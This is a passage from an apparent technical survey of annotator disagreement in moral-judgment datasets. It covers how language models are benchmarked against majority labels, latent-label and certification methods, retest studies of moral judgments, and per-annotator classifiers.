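u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.881

which gives u = 0.82. On the other 18% of items, the majority outvotes one annotator in three, so the average annotator matches the majority on 1 − 0.18/3, or 94%, of all items.

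That figure overstates the annotators' accuracy because their own votes helped form the majority. A fairer comparison is with a fourth person from the same population, scored against the majority of the other three. If people divided in the same proportion on every item, as in dataset A, this person would match the majority 92.6% of the time. If all the disagreement fell on evenly split items, as in dataset B, they would match it 88.1% of the time. The true value lies between the two (worked arithmetic). The models score near the bottom of this range, so they may do about as well as a new annotator or about four points worse. The best attainable score is also uncertain, since it would be 98.8% in the first case and 88.1% in the second.

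The chance-corrected figures make the models look much better than this. Machidon and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.849 to 0.857 for the three models and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755 for the annotators. These values imply a chance agreement of about 0.22 for the models but 0.51 for the annotators, so the kappas are not comparable. The models' chance level may be lower because the five parts of ETHICS, whose labels have different names, were pooled. Recalculated with the annotators' chance level, the models' kappas would be about 0.76 to 0.77.

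The models agreed with one another on 91.2% of items, more than any of them agreed with the human majority. This implies that two of these models both departed from the majority on about 7% of items, roughly three-fifths of each model's departures. Independent departures would coincide on little more than 1%. In one shared departure, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation because he sold him a nice truck. All the annotators thought this reasonable, and all three models disagreed. The models evidently have something in common that the annotators lack, perhaps because they were trained similarly. Judged only by their agreement with one another, the three models would look like a very reliable panel.

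### The same label for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked annotators and models for their reasons. In the part of ETHICS on duties, both could select any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The overlap between two selections is the number of principles that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. If one person selects harm and respect and another selects only harm, the overlap is 0.5.

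The average overlap between humans and models on these items was 0.235, which Machidon and colleagues single out as the strongest divergence. But the annotators' overlap with one another was only 0.265. The annotators therefore differed from the models only slightly more than they differed from one another, so the low figure alone is weak evidence that models reason differently from humans.

The difference is clearer in a question that asked for the single main reason an excuse succeeds or fails. Two annotators chose the same reason 63.2% of the time, while an annotator and a model did so 53.7% of the time. Annotators most often answered that the excuse was irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), while the three frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In one item, someone says they need not pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the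 excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant and every model called it morally wrong.

Label scores cannot detect this difference, although it could matter on new items. Someone who asks whether an excuse bears on the duty and someone who asks whether the story contains a wrong may give different labels when those questions have different answers. Claude and Gemini had nearly the same label scores, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the annotators'. The evidence is limited because the human reasons come from only five people, who may have shared a particular understanding of "irrelevant". As Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, a model's stated reason also may not be what produced its label.

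### Inferring the true labels

Skorski and Landowska compared models with people at judging whether a text expresses each of five moral foundations, using the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora and more than 250,000 human annotations. They used a *latent-label model* instead of majority labels. This kind of statistical model assumes each item has one true label and infers it together with each annotator's error rates. Theirs is a variant of the Dawid-Skene model.

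Take one foundation, such as care. The model assumes that each text either expresses care or does not, and that an unknown share π of the texts do. Each annotator has two unknown error rates, one for missing care where it is present and one for marking it where it is absent. A weak starting assumption is that annotators are right more often than wrong. If the error rates were known, the probability that text i has the true label k would follow from its annotations:

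Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Here zᵢ is the true label of text i, πₖ is the share of texts with true label k, and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator j would give the label they gave if the true label were k. The product includes everyone who labelled the text. Under the starting assumption, the fitting procedure finds the values of π and the error rates that together best explain all the labels. It assigns low error rates to annotators whose labels match the common pattern and gives their labels more weight.

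Skorski and Landowska add each language model to the fit as one more annotator, so the model's label can change the inferred truth against which they score both the model and the people. Suppose that 20% of texts express care and that three annotators have the study's average human error rates, missing 52.7% of positive texts and wrongly marking 10.1% of negative ones. If only one of them marks a text, Bayes' rule gives a 29% probability that it expresses care. If a model with a miss rate of 19.4% and a false alarm rate of 16.1% also marks the text, the probability rises to 67%.

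Skorski and Landowska found these average error rates for the three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models missed far less moral content than people did but raised somewhat more false alarms. When Skorski and Landowska ranked annotators by balanced accuracy, the models typically placed in the top quarter. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive texts correctly marked and the share of negative texts correctly left unmarked.

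Balanced accuracy gives positive and negative texts equal weight even when positive ones are rare. At the average error rates, the models would have higher ordinary accuracy than the average annotator only if more than about 15% of texts expressed the foundation. Below that, the annotator would be right more often, because the models' extra false alarms on the many negative texts would outnumber the extra positives they find (worked arithmetic). Only about 13% of Reddit comments had care as their majority label, and 2% had purity.

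The ranks also vary between tasks. Claude ranked near the middle of the annotators on Twitter and Reddit at judging whether a text has any moral content, and DeepSeek and Llama ranked close to the bottom on Reddit for the same task. Only six people annotated the Reddit corpus, so a model in the 86th percentile on it came second out of seven.

The news corpus has only about 1.3 human labels per text, so the language model's label is often half of the evidence. If every text had exactly one human label, no explanation would fit the labels better than one in which the language model is always right and every mismatch is a human error. Some texts have more, which limits this problem, but the high ranks on news are still weaker evidence than the number of annotators suggests. However, adding a model to the fit does not guarantee it a high rank, since GPT-5 mini ranked close to the middle on three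 of the five foundations.

An independent expert also reviewed posts in which a model had marked much more moral content than people had, and sided with the model in most cases. No annotator had marked any moral content in a comment that called a therapist's breach of confidence immoral, which looks like a clear mistake. Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as inviolable. Another reader might reasonably think this goes too far. The expert saw only posts on which the model had marked more, so the review could not show how often people correctly marked something the model had missed.

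### How the rule for the true label changes the result

The latent-label model assumes that each text has one true label, so it cannot represent two legitimate readings. Suppose that 60% of annotators consistently take a certain kind of tweet to be about fairness and 40% consistently do not. The fitted model would treat one group's answer as true and the other's as an error. "Accuracy" then means agreement with a weighted consensus, and a "missed" foundation is one that the consensus includes but the annotator did not mark. Assuming a single true label is easier to defend when annotators judge whether a text appeals to fairness than when they judge whether an act is wrong, because people dispute whether the second question has a single true answer.

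Using a different rule to set the true label can change whether the model or the annotators appear better. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which 20% of texts truly express care and three annotators and a language model have the study's average error rates. It also assumes that errors are independent. All figures except the first row's error rates are calculated from these assumptions.

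| What counts as positive | Share of texts | Model finds | Annotator on the panel finds | New annotator finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that truly express care | 20% | 81% | 47% | 47% |
| Texts marked by at least two of three annotators | 11% | 68% | 73% | 40% |
| Texts marked by any of three annotators | 39% | 44% | 45% | 26% |

The answers from the model and the annotators do not change between rows, but the model is far ahead of the panel's annotators in the first row, slightly behind them in the second and level with them in the third. Under the any-annotator rule, an annotator on the panel cannot make a false alarm, because their own mark is enough to make a text positive, while about 40% of the model's marks would count as false alarms. The comparison with a new annotator is more stable because neither that person nor the model contributed to the reference label. The model finds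 more of the positive texts than the new annotator in every row.

Skorski and Landowska describe two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, in part because of these rules. Bulla and colleagues (2025) used a strict majority and concluded that language models were superior to people. According to Skorski and Landowska, this rule excluded nuanced moral content and kept only the less ambiguous cases. Bulla and colleagues also ranked each annotator against the others' labels, a comparison similar to the table's last column. Skorski and Landowska's own earlier paper, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it, and found that models missed more than expected. In the table, the model finds 68% of positive texts under the strict-majority rule but 44% under the any-annotator rule, so the two studies could have reached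 different conclusions even if their models performed equally well. Anyone who claims that a model is "better than human" therefore needs to state which rule was used and whether the annotators' own votes were part of the reference.

### Certifying a model without true labels

Xu and colleagues asked whether human labels alone can prove that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. They assume that every item has a true label that nobody can observe. Their method compares an upper limit on human accuracy with a lower limit on the model's accuracy.

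A model is certified as better than the average annotator if the lower limit on its accuracy exceeds the upper limit on theirs. For a large group of annotators, the upper limit is the square root of pairwise agreement, as explained earlier. The lower limit is the share of items on which the model matches the aggregated human label, such as the majority label. This lower limit assumes that, when the aggregated label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat the wrong one. The model then corrects the majority's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority.

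For the 500 items from ETHICS, the limit is the square root of 0.881, which is 0.939. The strict version for only three annotators is 0.960. The models score 0.883 to 0.889, below both limits, so the method certifies none of them. This does not show that the models are worse than people, because both limits are cautious. The method also needs a lot of data. With 500 items and this level of human agreement, even a model that matched every majority label would be certified with a confidence of only about 0.63 (worked arithmetic).

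Xu and colleagues applied the method to two language tasks without moral content. The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best model scored 0.919 against a human limit of 0.879, and with 10,000 test items the confidence was 0.9999. The second task was to classify texts as positive or negative. A model scored 0.971 against a limit of 0.939, but with only 1,821 items the confidence was 0.62.

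The condition on the model is hard to justify for moral items. If the majority is wrong on 10% of items and a model always copies the majority, the lower limit on its accuracy would be 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they may well repeat mistakes that most annotators make. Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on pictures in which people named the most common colour or shape, so the right answer could be found by counting. They recommend collecting some true labels to check the assumptions in other tasks, but moral datasets have no agreed source for such labels.

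### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test of whether a model does as well as one more annotator would. The test doesn't require true labels, but it does require at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the left-out annotator. Whichever has more agreement gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The model beats that annotator if the share of items on which it gets a point is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model passes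 if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

This avoids the mismatch between individuals and majorities, because the model and the left-out person are compared with the same reference. But the allowance makes the test easier to pass. With enough items, a newcomer as good as the existing annotators would pass, and so would a slightly worse one. In trials of six models on ten datasets, none about moral judgment, at least one model passed on each of nine datasets with some form of prompt.

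The test favours the majority's answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the measure is accuracy, a model that always gives the annotators' majority vote gets the highest possible result. In dataset A, a model that gives the more common answer to every item has the same advantage. With three annotators, the model does at least as well as the left-out person on 99.2% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 87.2%. In dataset B both figures are 92%, because neither answer is more common on evenly split items (worked arithmetic).

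*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%, allowing for sampling error.

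In Scruples, one of their 20 datasets, alpha among the human labels was 0.38. It rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one annotator and to 0.39 with GPT-5.6 Terra, but fell to 0.08 with the small model Llama 3.2 3B. A model that often gives the more common answer can be expected to raise alpha, as Gemini did. Replacing one of three annotators with a perfect predictor would raise alpha from 0.36 to 0.52 in dataset A but leave it at 0.36 in dataset B (worked arithmetic).

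Omar and colleagues compared their test with true accuracy using photographs with known contents. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a true answer and people usually find it. However, Omar and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

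A model can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. In a simulation with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. In a real dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all annotators together, but three of them failed against Latinx annotators alone. Omar and colleagues also propose a stricter version, in which a model fails if it makes the panel agree noticeably more than people do. On contested moral items, this version would fail a model for always siding with the majority, which the standard version counts in its favour.

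### Reading a high score

Suppose a benchmark resembles dataset A and its reference is a majority vote of five. Human pairwise agreement is 68%, and the highest expected score is 94.2%. A score of 85% is well above human agreement, but we would expect it from a fairly good predictor of majority votes, and it leaves room for improvement. A score of 98% needs explaining, because it is higher than we would expect even from a model that predicted exactly how people divide on every item. On a small benchmark it could be luck, as explained earlier.

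A model may also score this high because the labels leaked into its training data. Collecting new labels for the same items is a good way to check, because a panel of five sometimes picks the less common answer by chance, and only a model that has seen the labels would reproduce those chance results. A model that had memorised all the old majority labels would score 100% against them but only about 89% against a new panel. A model that had never seen the labels but always gave the more common answer would score about 94% against either panel (worked arithmetic). Machidon and colleagues relabelled their ETHICS items, which avoided scoring models against labels that were already public.

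An artefact, meaning something other than the item's content, may also affect both the model's answers and the reference labels. If crowdworkers consult a chatbot, for example, a related model will match their labels more often than knowledge of human opinion would allow. A forum post may also contain a later edit in which the author accepts the verdict, from which the model can infer how the vote went. Researchers cannot detect the chatbot problem by collecting new labels if the new workers use chatbots too, so they would have to control how people produce the labels. By contrast, a cue that sways the annotators themselves, such as swearing in a story, is already part of the best attainable score because it changes how people divide on the item. Such a cue can help a model exceed human agreement but not the best attainable score.

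None of these scores shows that a model has better moral judgment than people. In dataset A, a model scores 94.2% by siding with the majority on every item, and it would score the same if the dissenting 20% were right about some items. With the photographs, researchers could check the annotators against what the pictures showed. A claim of better moral judgment would need a comparable standard, independent of the annotators' labels, and whether one exists is a philosophical question.

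## Asking the same people the same moral question again

Suppose 80% of the labels on an item are "wrong" and 20% are "not wrong". A fifth of people may firmly believe the act is acceptable and would say so every time, or everyone may waver and answer "wrong" 80% of the time. If researchers have only one label from each annotator, they can't tell which is true without asking the same people again.

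| Item split 80/20 | A fifth firmly dissent | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Agreement of one person with their own earlier answer | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Best score without knowing who is judging | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best score knowing who is judging and how they usually answer | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If a fifth of people firmly dissent, a predictor without information about which annotator gave each label can score only 80%. Identifying the annotator would help, but not if everyone wavers, because then even a person's own answer from last week is a poor guide to their answer today.

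The two situations also need different remedies. In both, a panel of five will have a majority for the less common answer about 6% of the time. If the dissenters are firm, asking the same five people again changes nothing, and only a larger panel would help. If everyone wavers, asking each of the five eleven times would almost always produce a majority for "wrong", the more common answer.

### Stable and occasional variation

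Most real items probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the probability that a particular person answers "wrong" on a given occasion, and p the average of q over the population. The variation in the labels then has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

The variance of q is the stable part, which comes from people leaning different ways. The average of q(1 − q) is the occasional part, which comes from people departing from their own leaning. Two people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a person asked twice gives two different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives

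occasional share = disagreement within a person / disagreement between people

The occasional share is 0 if the dissenters are firm and 1 if everyone wavers. Even a modest rate of slips can account for much of the variation. Suppose that 87.5% of people lean towards "wrong", the rest lean the other way, and everyone answers against their own leaning one time in ten. The labels then split 80/20, and the occasional share is 0.18/0.32, or 56%.

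### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave the same people the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the stories harder to recognise. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 288 participants in the first two rounds and 241 in the third.

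On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a dilemma between the first two rounds, by about two points. An average of 14% moved to the other side of the midpoint, with the share ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Most participants reversed on no more than two dilemmas, and 46% never did.

The correlation between the two rounds ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas, with an average of 0.66. If ratings vary about as much in both rounds, this correlation is the share of the differences between people that is stable. On average, therefore, roughly two-thirds of the disagreement about a dilemma was stable over a week, and one-third was specific to a single round.

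Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare their correlation of 0.66 with earlier results and conclude that dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. Helzer and colleagues also found 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas in 2017, and the correlations for questionnaires and interviews about morality ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. However, Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, and the questionnaires also combine several answers. An average should be steadier than a single rating, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's single ratings are, if anything, more stable than the comparison suggests.

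People may change a moral judgment for a good reason, for example after thinking about it or discussing it with a friend. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in three ways. A reasoned change should last, but participants who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had almost five times the odds of reversing it again by the third. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness hardly predicted who would change. When asked, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking or talking about it, but they accounted for 17% of the changed ratings and 19% of the reversals, only slightly more than their share of the sample. People are often wrong about why they change their answers, but the three results together make it unlikely that reflection explains most of the changes.

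### Who should get the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the order of the patients and their features changed. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, in which each of the six pairs appeared twice per session.

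They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice. According to the abstract, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time, but the tables give 10 to 14% for the four cases that clearly divided people. Three of these four cases come from the larger study, which reports both how people split and how stable individuals' answers were. The other figures in the table below are calculated. A person who gives their usual answer 80% of the time agrees with their own earlier answer only 68% of the time, so agreement within a person is lower than stability.

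| Split over the two patients | Stability | Agreement between two people | Agreement within one person | Occasional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 / 37 | 85.8% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 53 / 47 | 86.4% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 72 / 28 | 87.9% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 42% |

Roughly three-fifths of the disagreement about these cases was stable, and the rest came from people changing their own answers between rounds. Correcting for the limited number of repeats would raise the second share by a few points. A predictor given only the population's split on each case would match a randomly chosen answer 63% of the time on average, while one also given each person's usual choice would match it about 87% of the time. Most of the apparent limit on accuracy in a single round of labels therefore comes from missing information about who is judging.

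The three pairs that the researchers designed to be easy showed the reverse. The rarer choice made up 0.3 to 0.8% of answers, and people departed from their own usual choice 0.4 to 1.0% of the time. Nearly all dissenting answers therefore came from people who usually agreed with the majority. A lone dissent on an easy item is probably a slip, while on a contested item it is more likely to be the person's settled view.

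Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes on the contested cases. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer. In the most evenly split case, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used those weights to estimate how close the two patients were in that person's judgment. On the contested cases, people were less stable when the two patients were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap between the patients.

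In another analysis, Boerstler and colleagues trained statistical models on participants' answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models trained on different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models trained on all the sessions of different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models trained on a single session contained more estimation error. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, with no inconsistency, models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

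*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study using the same kind of question, analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one, as we would expect if variation in a person's answers over time limits the accuracy of even a model trained on that person.

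Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when the case was harder and when their reasoning was more complex, and concluded that the changes are not just "random noise". That conclusion doesn't follow from the link with difficulty. Their measure of difficulty comes from a model in which people choose at random, with probabilities near one half when the patients are nearly equal. Such a model predicts the most changes on the hardest cases, so the link doesn't show whether people had reasons for changing their answers.

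Their evidence about gradual change is more informative. Some participants relied on fewer features over the sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that reflect better-formed views and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they acknowledge that a record of choices is not enough to tell the two apart.

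### How rarely researchers ask twice

Studies like these are uncommon. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of moral dilemma tests, found no longitudinal studies of the process dissociation measure, which scores people's concern for outcomes and for moral rules separately. In natural language processing, *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that report within-person agreement, more than half of them about machine translation. In most of the 56, annotators saw the repeated items in the same session, and 15 papers do not give enough information to work out the interval between repeats.

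Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, using 50 items from each of four existing datasets, all with high disagreement among the original annotators. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled every item twice, two weeks apart. None of the tasks requires a moral judgment, though deciding whether a text is offensive comes close. The values in the last column are calculated.

| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement within one person | Occasional share |
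|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Annotators changed about a quarter of their labels, and even the most consistent of them changed 18.5%. The researchers had expected people to hold steadier views on offensiveness and sentiment than on the two linguistic questions, but the data did not support this. The share of disagreement that was stable was largest on whether one sentence follows from another, which people usually regard as an objective question.

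The occasional share is about twice as high for offensive texts as for the kidney cases. The studies differ in more than their subject, so we can't conclude from this that people's views on offensiveness are less firm than their views on the kidney cases. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, while Abercrombie and colleagues say inattention may explain some of the inconsistency they found. A dataset about offensive language may still contain far less value disagreement than the low agreement among its annotators suggests.

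Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading the two kinds of agreement together. If people disagree with one another but are consistent with themselves, an item probably reflects different perspectives. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labels are poor. To test this, two researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not explain the agreement figures, so the experiment failed to validate the scheme. However, the test was too weak to count for much either way. The two researchers hardly agreed with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and because only sixteen people answered twice, the standard error of within-person agreement for a single item works out at about 11 points.

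### Removing slips from the labels

If researchers know how often people depart from their own usual answers, they can estimate how a population would divide if everyone gave their usual answer. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for this and uses it to rescore existing classifiers. It defines an annotator's *primary label* for an item as the label that person would give most often if they judged it many times without remembering earlier answers.

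The method starts from items that some annotators labelled twice. If each label has a probability f of differing from the annotator's primary label, two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them has flipped. The rate of self-disagreement r is therefore 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = ½ × [1 − √(1 − 2r)]

Few datasets have enough repeats to calculate f for every item, so Gordon and colleagues group items by how the labels split and estimate one value for each group. They then correct the split. With two labels, the observed share of a label consists of people who prefer it and did not flip, plus people who prefer the other one and did. Solving for the share who prefer it gives

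corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

with negative values set to zero. Finally, they draw about ten new labels per item from the corrected shares and score the model against all of them.

For the item at the start of this section, the correction gives the right answer in both situations. If the dissenters are firm, f is 0 and the split stays at 80/20. If everyone wavers, r is 0.32 and f is 0.2, so the corrected share is 0.6/0.6, or 100%. A model that answers "wrong" would then score 80% against the collected labels but 100% against what people usually think.

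Gordon and colleagues' main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, with about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55 to 60% of annotators called toxic, annotators disagreed with themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.18. If 60% of the labels on a comment are "toxic", the corrected split is about 65/35. (The paper's worked example gives 54% and 28%, which does not follow from its formula.) About 61% of the variation on this comment is occasional, yet removing it shifts the split by only five points, because slips by dissenters partly offset slips by the majority. A high occasional share therefore doesn't mean that people would agree if they were more careful.

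The next table shows scores for a model that always answers with the majority label, which by definition scores 100% against majority labels. The measure is accuracy for every task except the toxic comments, where it is ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Task | Score against every label collected | Score against corrected labels |
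|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |

For the toxic comments, the score falls below perfect almost entirely because the model is compared with individuals instead of majorities. Removing slips recovers little of the lost score. A real classifier for the same comments had a ROC AUC of 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the corrected ones. On this evidence, a model with near-perfect scores on the usual test would still make decisions that many people consistently reject.

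Gordon and colleagues describe the scores in the last column as the highest any classifier could reach. That is right for accuracy but wrong for ROC AUC, because a model that gives each comment a graded score can rank comments better than one that only answers yes or no. The rise for credibility is also doubtful. That dataset has no repeated labels, so the researchers estimated f from how often a statistical model failed to predict an annotator's label, which counts a consistent but unusual opinion as a slip. For the toxic comments, this method gave a ROC AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734.

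They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the most frequent label as that person's usual one. The correction closed 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy against the usual labels, and 36% of the gap for ROC AUC. Most of the error remained, possibly because the method assumes that everyone changes their answers at the same rate on similar items. In the kidney study, some people never changed their answer to a contested case, but others split their answers almost evenly.

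### Reading a repeated answer

Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes people look more stable than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues found two papers that tested the effect of the interval, one on matching words between languages and one on rating sentiment, and in both, annotators became less consistent as the interval grew. Immediate checks detect very little inconsistency. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral ratings for pictured situations, annotators had to reconfirm a rating whenever a model's rating differed by at least a point, and they changed 6.9% of these ratings. By comparison, about half of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed their ratings after a week, though they used a somewhat finer scale. A longer interval reduces the effect of memory but leaves more time for real changes of mind, so no interval isolates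 slips completely.

People who return for later sessions may also be unusually careful. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only a third completed three sessions. If those who dropped out were less attentive, the published figures overstate how stable annotators are in general.

A stable answer may still be a mistake, because an annotator who misunderstands the instructions will probably misunderstand them again two weeks later. In the Twitter corpus, for example, at least one annotator seems to have applied the authority label far more widely than the others. Repeating the task would probably have produced the same labels and made the misunderstanding look like a difference in values.

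A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may choose different ones at different times without changing their view. That person might stand by both choices, so the change is not noise in the sense of a label the annotator would reject. The form of the question creates the inconsistency, and an option such as "either patient" would remove much of it. To find out whether a changed answer was a slip, researchers could show people both answers and ask which they endorse. Keswani and colleagues similarly recommend asking for reasons as well as choices.

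### When stable differences count as noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" more broadly in *Noise*, their 2021 book on professional judgments such as prison sentences and insurance premiums. They define it as unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. This includes occasional variation, when one judge decides differently on different days, and stable differences between judges, when one is harsher than another in general or only towards certain offences.

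This makes sense for a court, because a defendant should not serve longer for being assigned a stricter judge, however sincere that judge's views. Similarly, if a hospital with one kidney let whichever doctor was on duty choose between the patients, all of the disagreement in the kidney study would be noise in this broad sense, including the three-fifths that was stable.

Whether the variation is unwanted depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who wants to know what a population values needs to keep the stable part. A benchmark that scores models against one random annotator does not distinguish between the two parts. Using the majority answer of a large panel instead nearly removes both parts from the reference label, but people who firmly dissent will still disagree with a model that matches it.

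## Whether dissent follows the annotator, the group or the instructions

Asking annotators the same question twice shows which dissent is stable, but they may repeat a label because of their values, a misunderstanding or a general tendency to use that label. Researchers have therefore looked for the source of stable dissent in individual annotators, the groups they belong to and the instructions they follow.

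### Predicting one annotator's labels

If annotators disagreed only by chance, knowing who labelled a text would not help a model predict the label. *Learning Moral Diversity* tests this on the Twitter corpus, where it counts 23 annotators. For each moral foundation, an annotator labels a tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither.

The classifier is built on BERT, an older language model that turns each tweet into 768 numbers. An ordinary classifier uses these to compute a score for each of the three labels and converts the scores into probabilities, which are the same whoever is labelling. The researchers added a layer that adjusts the scores for each annotator. The simpler version adds three numbers per annotator, one for each label:

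adjusted scores = shared scores for the tweet + the annotator's three numbers

Suppose the shared scores for care, harm and neither are 0, 1 and 2, which give probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Adding an annotator's numbers, say 0, +1 and −1, changes the scores to 0, 2 and 1, and "harm" becomes the most likely label at 67%. The adjustment is the same for every tweet, so it can only represent a general readiness to use a label. The detailed version gives each annotator separate weights for 256 features of the tweet. It could learn, for example, that one annotator sees harm in tweets about the police and another does not.

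The table shows how well each version predicted individual annotators' labels on new tweets, measured by macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Foundation | Annotator unknown | Three numbers per annotator | Detailed weights per annotator | Gain from detailed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
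| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Some of the disagreement must therefore be regular, since random slips contain nothing that a model could learn and apply to new tweets.

However, annotators can disagree regularly for reasons other than their values. When the researchers replaced the three learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each annotator used each label, the classifier did about as well. So about four of the ten points gained can come from knowing that one annotator marks harm often and another seldom. The annotator who marks it often may be more sensitive to harm, or may just think a faint hint of it justifies the label.

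The other six points depend on what the tweet says, which is closer to what a difference in values would produce. But annotators worked on different topics, and some groups shared no tweets, so the detailed weights may partly describe the topics an annotator saw. When the researchers used all 23 sets of weights to predict labels for every tweet and averaged the results, the detailed version matched majority labels substantially less well than an ordinary classifier. They attribute this partly to using annotators' weights on tweets unlike any those annotators had seen.

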